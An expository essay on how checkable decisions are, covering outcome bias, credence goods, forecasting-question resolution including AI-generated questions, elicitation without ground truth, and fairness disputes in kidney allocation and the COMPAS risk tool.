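# Measuring how checkable a decision is

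## What it means to check a decision

Checkability is how easily, quickly and reliably someone can find out whether a decision was right. Some mistakes are found within minutes, others only after years, and some never, because the evidence that would reveal them does not exist. Economists classified goods and political scientists classified government agencies in similar ways long before today's AI systems, and the prospect of handing decisions to those systems has given people a practical reason to measure checkability.

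Merging a code change, which means adding it to the shared copy of a team's program, is a decision that is relatively easy to check. The team needs to know whether the new code does what they wanted and whether it has broken anything that used to work. Automated tests can check much of this in minutes. If the tests miss a fault, users often run into it soon, and the team can restore the old version and compare the two. The team would also like to know whether the change will make later work on the program harder, but no quick test can show that.

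Suppose a public funder commits money to a ten-year research programme. To judge whether the decision was right, one would need to know what the programme found, what the findings were worth, how much of the work would have gone ahead anyway, and what the same money would have bought elsewhere. The findings arrive over a decade, and their worth may take longer to show. Nobody ever observes what the money would have bought elsewhere. Even if the programme finds nothing, funding it may still have been a good decision at the time.

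Most decisions lie between these two. A drug regulator approves a cancer drug for sale. A judge releases a defendant before trial. The trustees of a pension fund keep a fund manager for another year. A transplant service allocates a donor kidney to one of the many patients on a waiting list.

The *decider* is the person, institution or AI system whose decision is at issue. A *check* is any procedure that returns a verdict on that decision, such as a test, an audit, an expert review or an observed outcome. Checks can err, so we also need a *ground truth*, the fact or accepted standard used to judge the check's verdict. For example, a code change may pass every test and still be faulty because the tests missed a case. The ground truth is what the program actually does for its users, and the tests are an easier substitute for it.

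*Verification cost* is the labour, money and computing needed to check one decision to a stated reliability. The definition includes reliability because a glance at a code change takes far less work than a line-by-line review but catches far fewer errors. *Feedback delay* is the time from a decision to the outcome that shows whether it was right. It can be hours for a code merge and years for a cancer drug judged by survival. *Noise* is variation in outcomes or verdicts that does not come from the quality of the decision. For example, a fund manager can beat the market for three years by luck, and two reviewers can grade the same research proposal differently. The *counterfactual outcome* is what would have happened under the option not taken. When a judge holds a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court, and statisticians can only estimate it.

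### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Judging a decision by its outcome is the most natural check, but it can make a sound decision look bad, because a reasonable gamble sometimes loses. Decision analysts consider this elementary, but people who judge decisions for a living, in courts or on boards, usually know the outcome before they start. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran five experiments to test whether people can set that knowledge aside.

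In the first, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case described a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students read this case twice, well apart in the sequence, once with the operation succeeding and once with the man dying. They gave the physician's decision a mean rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information both times.

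Across all seven matched pairs of cases, students rated the successes an average of 0.70 points higher than the failures. This probably understates the effect, because many students said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Eight of the students were asked afterwards whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but all seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight also said they had not let the outcome influence them, but all four tended to rate the successes higher.

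The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the text said, so in a later experiment Baron and Hershey used bets settled by a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. A man chooses between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They were also told how the option he rejected would have turned out. When he took the sure $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. So even a judge who learns the result of the rejected option, which is rare in medicine, can still misjudge the decision, because one spin of the wheel carries almost no information about whether the bet was a good one.

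The experiment closest to the problem of delegation involved 111 students in a class on decision-making, each of whom saw only one version of the story. They imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards, with a red card paying both of them $20. Half the cards in the ordinary deck were red, while the mix in the "mystery deck" was unknown. The imagined student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, and makes less sense after a red one. The student who lost both times had therefore decided better than the student who won both times. But the respondents tended to favor the student who won. After two wins, 13 of them became more willing to let this student choose on their behalf and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and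 12 became less willing.

These experiments mostly had small groups of students judge invented cases, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a courtroom or an investment committee. There is stronger evidence that the effect exists. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a pre-registered replication of the first experiment, found it again with 692 online participants. Unlike in the original, different people read the successes and the failures.

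Outcomes can still be useful evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which a judge should use them. First, when the judge does not know what the decider knew, a bad result is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision, especially if the decider has a motive to mislead others about what they knew. Second, when the decision is one of many similar ones, the judge can learn about the odds from their outcomes, as one can learn about the mystery deck from repeated draws. A single outcome adds nothing if the odds are already known. The example decisions differ greatly in how many outcomes they provide, since courts release thousands of defendants, while a funder may launch only a few ten-year programmes in a generation.

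### Checks before the act and after it

If outcomes are such treacherous evidence, one might prefer to examine the decision before anyone acts on it. A check before the act reviews the reasons or the plan. A check after the act observes results. Each of the six decisions allows some of both:

| Decision | Check before the act | Check after the act | Counterfactual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging a code change | Run the tests, read the code | Watch for faults in use | How the program would have run unchanged |
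| Approving a cancer drug | Review the trial data | Follow patients who take the drug | How the same patients would have fared without it |
| Releasing a defendant | Review the file and the judge's reasons | See whether he returns to court and stays out of trouble | What detention would have led to |
| Keeping a fund manager | Examine strategy and fees | Compare returns with the market | What a replacement would have earned |
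| Funding a research programme | Have experts review the proposal | Assess the findings and their use | What the money would have produced elsewhere |
| Allocating a donor kidney | Confirm that the choice follows the allocation rules | Follow the patient and the transplanted kidney | How another patient would have done with it |

Checking a decision before acting on it can stop a mistake, and the check is immune to outcome bias because there is no outcome yet. Its weakness is the lack of ground truth. Reviewers can establish that a research plan is coherent and that its budget adds up, but the central idea may still be wrong in a way that only doing the work will reveal. A check after the act can use the actual results, but it comes later and the results are noisy.

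The counterfactual outcomes are mostly unobservable, with two partial exceptions. A software team can run the old version of a program beside the new one. Trustees can often look up what a rival manager earned over the same years, since that manager's fund kept trading. The transplant service can't observe how another patient would have done with the kidney, because only one patient could receive it.

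An auditor can examine a decider's reasons even years after the event. Baron and Hershey similarly suggest re-analysing a decision that turns out badly from the decider's point of view at the time. This is difficult because of hindsight bias as well as outcome bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975 that people who know how something ended overestimate how likely that ending looked beforehand. A record the decider made at the time, with the options and the estimated odds, gives the auditor better evidence than memory.

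### Goods and agencies

Buyers face a version of this problem whenever they shop. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when the buyer can learn their quality. Buyers can judge a *search good* by inspecting it before they pay, but they learn the quality of an *experience good* by using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer cannot establish even after using it.

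Repairs are the standard example. When the car runs again, the customer knows that the fault has gone, but not whether the old part would have lasted another five years. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) describe how customers may still worry after paying that the expert charged for a service he never provided, or that the treatment was unnecessary. Somebody with access to the workshop could check whether the mechanic fitted the part. Checking whether the car needed it requires knowing what would have happened without the repair, and a closer look at the repaired car may not show that.

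Much of a cancer drug's effect on an individual patient is a credence good in this sense. A patient who lives four years cannot tell how many of them she owes to the drug. A regulator with trial data on hundreds of patients can judge the drug's effect better, so the same treatment can be uncheckable for the patient and fairly checkable for the regulator. A single decision can also fall into more than one class. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* describes search and experience *qualities*, so a single product can have some of each. Likewise, a code change has some qualities that a test reveals before the merge and others that appear only under heavy use.

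In political science, James Q. Wilson developed a similar scheme for classifying government agencies, drawing on studies of American bureaucracies as different as the Postal Service, the public schools and the Central Intelligence Agency (Wilson, 1989). It depends on whether managers can observe outputs, meaning the work that staff do, and outcomes, meaning what changes in the world as a result. Managers can observe both in a *production* agency, only outcomes in a *craft* agency, only outputs in a *procedural* agency, and neither in a *coping* agency. The scheme gives a manager some idea of what to check. When only the work is visible, for instance, managers tend to check whether staff followed the rules, as in the check on a kidney allocation that covers only the allocation rules.

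Resh and Cho (2019) write in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy* that scholars used this typology for decades without systematically measuring its dimensions. They coded more than 20,000 objectives from US federal agencies' performance reports between 2000 and 2012. They counted an objective as observable if its achievement could be attributed directly to the agency's own activities, and as unobservable if it depended on other actors or on social and economic conditions.

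That is a stricter test than visibility. A fund manager's return is public, but it depends so heavily on the market that it would probably fail. Resh and Cho then tested Wilson's proposition that career officials manage production and craft agencies better, while political appointees do better with the other two types. As Wilson expected, politicisation was associated with worse performance in production and craft agencies. Vacancies in appointed posts were associated with lower performance only in agencies that fitted none of his types. These results only partly support Wilson, and because they are associations, they cannot show that observability caused the difference. But the study does show that researchers can rate thousands of aims for something close to checkability, and then test whether the ratings are useful for deciding who should be in charge.

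### Delegation to AI systems

People now ask that question about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. *Delegation* here means giving a decider authority to act without approval of each decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it. One is "verifiability", defined as the "relative difficulty and cost associated with validating the task outcome". Where verifiability is high, as in mathematical proofs and formal code verification, the paper says delegation can be "trustless", meaning that the delegator can rely on the check instead of trusting the agent. Where it is low, as in open-ended research, the paper says the delegator needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. An ordinary merge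 is less verifiable than the paper's high-verifiability examples, because passing tests are much weaker evidence than a formal proof that the code is correct.

Three other properties on the list are easy to confuse with checkability. Criticality is how much harm a failure would do, reversibility is how far one can undo the effects, and subjectivity is how much success depends on preference rather than fact. These properties can vary separately. A logo is hard to call right or wrong, but a company can replace a bad one. A kidney allocation is critical and irreversible no matter how well anyone can check it, and Tomašev and his co-authors want tighter limits on authority for irreversible tasks however checkable they are.

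The effort and expense of verification also limit how much an organisation can delegate. In management research, *span of control* is the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI, asking how many agents a human expert can oversee without tiring and letting errors through. They add that rigorous monitoring of high-consequence tasks may cost so much that delegating to a human is cheaper.

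Their definition of "verifiability" is still a coarse basis for rating. It names difficulty and cost but omits feedback delay and noise. "Duration" appears elsewhere on the list, but it refers to the time a task takes to carry out, which can be much shorter than the wait for feedback. A regulator can sign a drug approval in a minute and wait years to learn whether patients live longer. The definition also concerns the task's outcome, and as the bypass patient illustrates, judging the outcome does not settle whether the decision was good. Published scales that score AI tasks for checkability have the same problem. Two decisions can get the same low score even though one needs only a longer wait and the other would stay unsettled however long the wait.

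## Stating a decision so that it can be checked

The question "Was it right to fund the programme?" is hard to answer partly because its wording is ambiguous. One member of the funder's board may take it to mean "did the programme produce anything useful?" and another "did we choose sensibly, given what we knew?" They could then read the same final report and reach opposite verdicts. The board has to settle which question it is asking before anyone can measure how long it takes to answer or how much that costs.

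Forecasters regularly face this problem when they write questions for forecasting platforms or for prediction markets, where people bet on events. Someone has to declare an answer, and other people lose reputation or money when it goes against them. Forecasters therefore try to write *resolvable questions*, whose answers independent judges will agree on by a stated date. The same method works for decisions, since most decisions rest on expectations about what will happen.

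### The clairvoyance test

Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped found decision analysis, proposed a test for whether a question is clear. He imagined a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and the future but will not interpret anything. The question is clear if she could answer it at once, without asking what it means.

"Will the cancer drug help patients?" fails the test because the clairvoyant would have to ask which patients, what counts as help, and what the drug is being compared with. A version that passes is "Will at least half of the patients who start the drug in 2027 be alive two years after their first dose?"

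The test covers only whether a question's meaning is clear. The clairvoyant can count patients whom no registry follows, so a question can pass even if no human can answer it. An unclear goal is a different problem from a clear goal that is hard to check. "Does this change make the program easier to maintain?" has an unclear goal, because engineers mean different things by it. "Does the program ever return a wrong total, for any input?" is clear, but there may be far too many inputs to try. Better wording fixes the first problem, but the second takes more evidence. Changing the question to "Does the program pass these 200 tests?" makes it easy to check, but leaves the original question unanswered.

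### Resolution criteria

*Resolution criteria* are the written rules for determining a question's answer from events. They specify what counts as a yes, the deadline, and the source that the resolver (whoever declares the answer) must consult. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, tells authors to ask about tangible facts that are not a matter of opinion. It gives asking when the United States will collapse as an example of a poor question, and prefers asking what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. Anyone can look up the score, but it measures political rights and civil liberties, and a country can collapse in other ways. The report may also not exist in 2050.

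Question writers prepare for such accidents with fallback rules. The simplest is to annul the question, so that nobody gets a score. For events that only partly happened, *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a post about the prediction market Manifold, recommends settling at a probability, such as 75% yes. This settles the dispute, but it brings back the personal judgement that written criteria are meant to avoid. Question writers can also name a substitute source or a referee in advance.

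In 2025, traders on the prediction market Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. The rules required a photograph or video of him in a suit, and named a consensus of credible reporting as the source. In late June he went to a NATO summit in The Hague in a dark jacket and trousers, and several news outlets called the outfit a suit. Some traders then tried to have the market settled as a yes, and others objected. Polymarket sends such disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, and in July the market settled as a no. Everyone had seen the same photographs, but the rules didn't define a suit. A clairvoyant would have asked for that definition first, since the rules already gave a source and a deadline.

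### How often questions fail

Moderators on the forecasting platform Metaculus review each question before it opens, and most vague ones need substantial editing, yet many questions still resolve ambiguously, according to the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions.

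In autumn 2025, Bosse and colleagues' system drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other AI agents rated each draft for quality, ambiguity and resolvability. The system kept only drafts with top marks on all three and then removed duplicates, which left 1,499. An expert forecaster settled a random 100 by hand and found that 3 needed annulling. From this, the team estimates an annulment rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.

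They present this as better than Metaculus, but the interval includes 8%. Their questions also all closed within about three months, which leaves a source much less time to disappear than a ten-year programme would. Of the three failures, one happened because a US government shutdown had halted data collection, and two because the source did not publish the figure needed to answer the question. An author can prevent the second kind of failure by looking up last year's figure before naming the source.

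Annulments also understate the number of badly written questions. Outside forecasters read 149 of the questions and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. One question that passed asks what US states will do if a government shutdown "occurs" between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A shutdown had begun on 1 October, so the resolver has to decide whether one already under way counts.

Resolvers make mistakes too. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro settled the 1,499 questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 voted where they split. The final answers differed from the expert's in 4 of the 100 cases. Two were plain errors, and two were questions that the system should have annulled. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes an older pipeline that discarded 2,095 of 4,763 generated questions (44%) because a second model with internet access either could not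 settle them or disagreed with the original answer. The second model may have been wrong in some of these cases, so the 44% is not an error rate for the questions.

### Measuring the clarity of a question

Agreement between resolvers can measure how checkable a decision is. Five people who had no part in writing the criteria can each use them to settle the question alone, and the score is the share who reach the most common answer. If four of them say yes, the share is 0.8. They should also be free to answer that the criteria do not settle the matter, but agreement on that answer should count as failure. Otherwise a question on which all five give up would get a perfect score.

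The three Gemini copies all agreed on 1,368 of the 1,499 questions, or 91%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because about 71% of the questions resolved to no and 29% to yes, so two resolvers who guessed at those rates without reading anything would agree 58% of the time. The copies were also far from independent. The two with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while the third, with different instructions, disagreed with each of them on at least 100. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they took a lack of search results as proof that it hadn't happened.

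The sanctions question is clear but hard to resolve because someone has to search the database. A second round, in which all the resolvers answer again using the same file of evidence, can distinguish this difficulty from bad wording. If they now agree, the evidence was hard to find, but if they still disagree, the wording is probably at fault. However, people who want different things from a decision may keep disagreeing however well it is written.

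The procedure is fairly quick for short factual questions. The expert, working by hand with AI assistance, took an average of 13 minutes to settle one, so five resolvers would need about an hour in total. For a decision whose results lie years away, the author can write several imaginary endings, including awkward ones, and ask the resolvers to settle the question for each. This will catch a missing definition, but the real ending may be one nobody imagined.

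### The research programme as a set of questions

Suppose the ten-year programme starts in 2027 and aims to develop a blood test for early pancreatic cancer. No single resolvable question will capture whether funding it was right. In a class that Edge (2015) published, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on forecasting tournaments, said that rigorously resolvable questions have to be "micro". He proposed clustering them to address a big question. A cluster for this programme might look like this:

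| Question | What settles it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2036, will the programme have published a test that finds 60% of stage I tumours, with false alarms in at most 1% of healthy people, in a study of at least 1,000 people? | The published paper | Useful findings about anything else |
| By the end of 2038, will a team without money from the programme have repeated that result? | A literature search by a named reviewer | Sound results that nobody tried to repeat |
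| By the end of 2041, will the US Food and Drug Administration have approved the test? | The agency's public records | Whether patients live longer |
| If the funder renews the grant in 2032, will the programme meet the first target? | The grant record and the paper | What happens without renewal |
| If the funder had refused the grant in 2027, would anyone have published such a test by 2036? | Nothing | What the money would have done for other research |

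The first four rows still need fallback rules. For example, the criteria should specify whether a study counts as the programme's work if two funders share its cost.

However carefully the board writes the rows, they will leave out some of what it cares about. A programme that proved that no such blood test can work would get a no on each of the first three rows, although it might save other funders a decade of effort. A chance discovery about diabetes would not count at all. The board also has to decide how much each row matters, because adding up the yeses would make a published paper count as much as an approved test.

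The rows also concern results, and a sound decision can have a bad result, as the bypass patient showed. The board can partly address this by writing down its odds before it commits the money. If it gave the first target a 15% chance and funded the programme because success would be worth so much, it should have expected failure. Its forecast would look poor only if, across many grants, such failures were much more or less frequent than it had predicted.

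### Why conditional questions are voided

The question in the fourth row applies only if the funder renews the grant. Otherwise, the resolver voids the question and nobody gets a score. Counting it as a no instead would give forecasters a reason to lower their probability of a yes to account for the chance of non-renewal.

A forecaster might think that a programme has a 40% chance of being renewed and, if renewed, a 70% chance of meeting its target. Forecasters are often graded by the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so a lower score is better. If non-renewal counted as a no, her best answer would be 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, which mixes her view of the science with her view of the funder's budget. If the question is voided when the programme isn't renewed, that case doesn't affect her expected score, and her best answer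 is 70%.

The drawback is that a void question can't be used to check anything. When the board asks both what will happen if it funds the programme and what will happen if it refuses, it will always have to void one of the two questions.

The gap between the two forecasts also does not show what the funding would achieve. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Reciprocal Scoring* with mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster may believe that a mandate saves lives and still predict more deaths if there is one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when an epidemic is bad. Similarly, forecasters may take a board's approval as a sign that a proposal is strong. The gap between their forecasts would then reflect the board's skill at choosing proposals as well as the effect of its money.

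Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters to suppose that the government introduces the policy immediately and nothing else changes at first. They compare the answer with a forecast made without this assumption. The wording is meant to isolate the policy's own effect, but it produces a question that, like the one in the last row of the table, no event will ever settle.

### When no answer will arrive

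*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding people for honest answers that nobody can verify. It advises against using them where the truth is available, even if only occasionally. For example, a funder could ask reviewers to predict whether each of ten studies will replicate, then pay to repeat one chosen at random. Since the reviewers don't know which one it will be, they have reason to be honest about all ten. Random audits like this help when checking is expensive, but they can't help with the last row, where there is nothing to audit.

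Karger and colleagues propose *reciprocal scoring* for such questions. It divides forecasters with strong records into two groups and pays each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to look for the truth can best predict its median by looking for the truth herself.

One worry is that everyone could agree on an answer that takes less work. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have settled on any of these, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. The modelled answer becomes the only stable one if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will always do the modelling, and if everyone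 who does it arrives at the same number.

A forecaster may also do better by ignoring something only she knows, such as an article in a language that few people read. The proposed remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Assuming independence is optimistic, since all 50 will miss the article if none of them reads the language.

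Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten short-term quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for bonuses based on the real outcomes. A second group competed to match the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, and a control group could win bonuses only by lottery. The first two groups did about equally well, with median standardised errors of −0.53 and −0.52, against −0.34 for the control group (lower is better). On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, the group matching the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting the outcomes.

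This is good evidence that trying to match experts can make people careful. But Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting people who probably knew more than they did and who were scored against real outcomes. The experiment does not show that two groups would make each other careful if neither was ever scored that way.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of US deaths from COVID-19. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can check those rankings directly, but the teams also forecast total deaths without any new policy, which can be compared with the actual number. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths. The actual number was just under 379,000, close to their 75th percentile, so they had allowed for a toll that high.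 Still, agreement between the teams does little to rule out a mistake that both make.

The mathematics behind the method has the same gap. In the model, a forecaster loses α times the squared distance between her forecast and the truth, and π times the squared distance between her forecast and the others' average. Her best forecast is

f = (αT + πM) / (α + π),

where T is her estimate of the truth and M is her estimate of the others' average. This equals her honest estimate when T and M are the same, and they are the same because the model assumes that everyone's information is correct on average. If everyone's information leans the same way, a bigger prize only buys a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

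Shared opinion is more useful for choosing what to ask. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's judgements, including judgements of which questions would be most informative. A board could use this method to choose the rows of its table, and then settle those rows by what actually happens where possible.

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40 of 100 scientists say that the programme was worth funding, and all 100 had predicted that 25 would. Each yes scores log(40/25), about 0.47, and each no scores log(60/75), about −0.22. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

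Prelec's rule assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, and so expect it to be more common than the crowd predicts. If the group is large and everyone starts from the same beliefs, nobody gains by lying while the others are honest. The rule improves on simply paying for matching answers because an uncommon answer can win if it is more common than expected. When people are paid for matching, Lehmann notes, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture does better to write "lynx", because few others will know the species.

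But the serum rewards sincerity, and the 40 scientists can be sincere and wrong. Lehmann adds that people can earn at least as much by coordinating on false answers, and that in practice their starting beliefs often differ. Most experiments have also tested something simpler than the serum, in which researchers told people that honesty would maximise their reward but didn't explain the scoring. This does make people more honest, for example about whether they recognise made-up names, but it might work just as well without a scoring rule. In one experiment, people saw their scores without being told that honesty was rewarded, and they too claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on.

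In a 2014 experiment, a related method called *peer prediction* produced less truthful reports than a fixed fee with no added incentive, because players quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. Honesty took no effort in this game, which favoured the fixed fee, but Lehmann concludes that there is too little evidence to recommend using any of these mechanisms yet in science, policy or business. A board that uses one to estimate what would have happened without its grant should record the result as expert opinion and keep it separate from the rows settled by actual events.

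## Telling contested correctness from unknown correctness

Reviewers can read a question the same way, look at the same evidence and still disagree about whether a decision was right. To find out why, we can ask whether they would still disagree if Howard's clairvoyant answered every factual question they had, including how things would have gone under the other option. If they would then agree, the right answer was only unknown, and better evidence would have helped. If they would still disagree, this is a case of *contested correctness*, which more data or a longer wait won't settle.

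### Two patients and one kidney

Suppose a donor kidney could go to a 30-year-old who has been on dialysis for one year or to a 60-year-old who has been on it for eight. Neither has diabetes or an earlier transplant. The US transplant system uses a formula to predict how long patients will survive after a transplant, which Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024) give in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*. For patients like these, it reduces to

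score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1),

where a lower score means longer predicted survival. The younger patient scores 0.45 and the older one 2.34. Her eight years on dialysis add 0.69 to her score, about as much as 15 extra years of age would. So the long wait that gives her a claim to the kidney also makes her look like a worse candidate for it. The US system uses this score only for the best 20% of donor kidneys, which it tries to match with the patients expected to live longest.

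Now suppose the clairvoyant reveals that the kidney would add 18 years to the younger patient's life and 7 to the older one's. People who have all the facts right can still disagree about who should get it. Someone who wants each kidney to add as many years as possible will choose the younger patient, while someone who thinks the longest wait should count most will choose the older one. A third person may ask whether the allocation rules give Black and white patients an equal chance, and that concern could favour somebody else on the list.

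### Other reasons for disagreement

Many arguments about kidneys are about facts. Two surgeons may disagree about how long a donor kidney will last because nobody can predict it well. The index used to rate kidneys in the US system correctly identifies which of two will fail sooner about 64% of the time, based on the figures in Dale and colleagues. Guessing would be right half the time.

A factual mistake can also distort a decision for years. US transplant programmes used a race-based equation that gave many Black patients less recorded waiting time than they were due. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates had their waiting times corrected by a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). The correction didn't require anyone to change their mind about how much waiting should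 count.

A vague standard can cause a different kind of dispute, in which officials want the same policy but disagree about whether it meets the standard. US federal rules require allocation policies "to achieve the best use of donated organs", a phrase quoted in the National Academies' *Saving More Lives and Enhancing Equity with Deceased Donor Organ Allocation Policies*. The best use could mean the most years of life, the fewest deaths on the waiting list or the fewest discarded kidneys. Officials can settle the dispute by defining the phrase, although they may discover while doing so that they want different things.

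The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US system, relies on both utility, meaning the greatest net benefit to the community, and equity, meaning a fair pattern of benefits, in its *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution*. These aims can conflict even when the consequences of a policy are clear. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* reconstructs the German system from data on 19,517 transplants and simulates removing a programme that gives older patients their own route to a kidney. In the simulation, younger adults' disadvantage in waiting time shrank and transplant survival improved slightly, but older patients found it harder to get a transplant. Even if the simulation were perfect, policymakers would still have to decide whether those gains justified the harm to older patients.

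People may also agree on a standard and apply it inconsistently. The OPTN's rules produce a ranked list of patients for each donated organ. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* reports that about 1 in 45 transplanted organs went to someone out of sequence in 2018, and nearly 1 in 5 in 2024. Some of these exceptions may be sensible, since a kidney that many hospitals have refused can spoil while staff work through the list. Checking the exceptions requires records and clear rules. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, now produces compliance reports on all 55 organisations that collect organs. A working group has also drafted a definition of an "offer", according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore have come from unclear rules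 about when a hospital had been offered an organ.

One dispute can combine several of these problems. *Should the Current Zero HLA ABDR-Mismatch Priority in Kidney Allocation System Continue?* objects that a proposed scoring system gives one point for a good tissue match and only 0.1 for a year of waiting, though the two have almost the same effect on how long a transplant lasts. Transplant data could show whether the effects are that similar. The paper also objects that the system gives more weight to long-lasting transplants and efficiency than to equal access, and no transplant data can show which aim is better.

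### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida uses it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with two years of arrest records, counting any score of 5 or more as higher-risk. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 45% of Black defendants who were not arrested again had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, the software had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

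Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score meant much the same for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own tables support this. Among those with higher-risk scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy judges, who are the software's customers, but that it looks very different to defendants whom the software wrongly labels as future criminals.

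Part of the argument was factual. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake with a cutoff date had inflated the share of reoffenders in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes how often a higher-risk score proves right, but hardly affects the error rates ProPublica criticized. The data also count arrests rather than crimes, so they will exaggerate a group's risk if police arrest its members more readily than others. Better records could resolve these questions. The remaining disagreement was about what a fair tool would do.

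A small example shows why the two sides couldn't both get what they wanted. Groups A and B each have 100 defendants, of whom 50 in A and 20 in B will reoffend. A tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 of 50 | 12 of 20 |
| Others flagged | 20 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
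| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 10% |

The tool is fair by Northpointe's standard, because flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, but badly biased by ProPublica's, because people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Suppose the designers change the tool so that it wrongly flags 20% of non-reoffenders in each group, while still catching 60% of reoffenders. It now flags 40 people in group A, of whom 30 (75%) reoffend, and 28 in group B, of whom 12 (43%) do. The error rates match, but judges would have good reason to treat a flag as more serious in group A.

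Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the conflict with one equation. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, FNR the share of reoffenders that the tool misses, and PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend. The tool correctly flags *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. The number of false alarms is that amount times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

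FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates *p*, their FPR and FNR can't both match. In the Broward data, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With ProPublica's overall PPV of 61% and FNR of 37% applied to both groups, the equation gives an FPR of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in base rates could produce most of the gap that ProPublica found.

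The gap can still do harm. If a higher-risk score added 100 days in jail, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about 21 more days on average than white defendants. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

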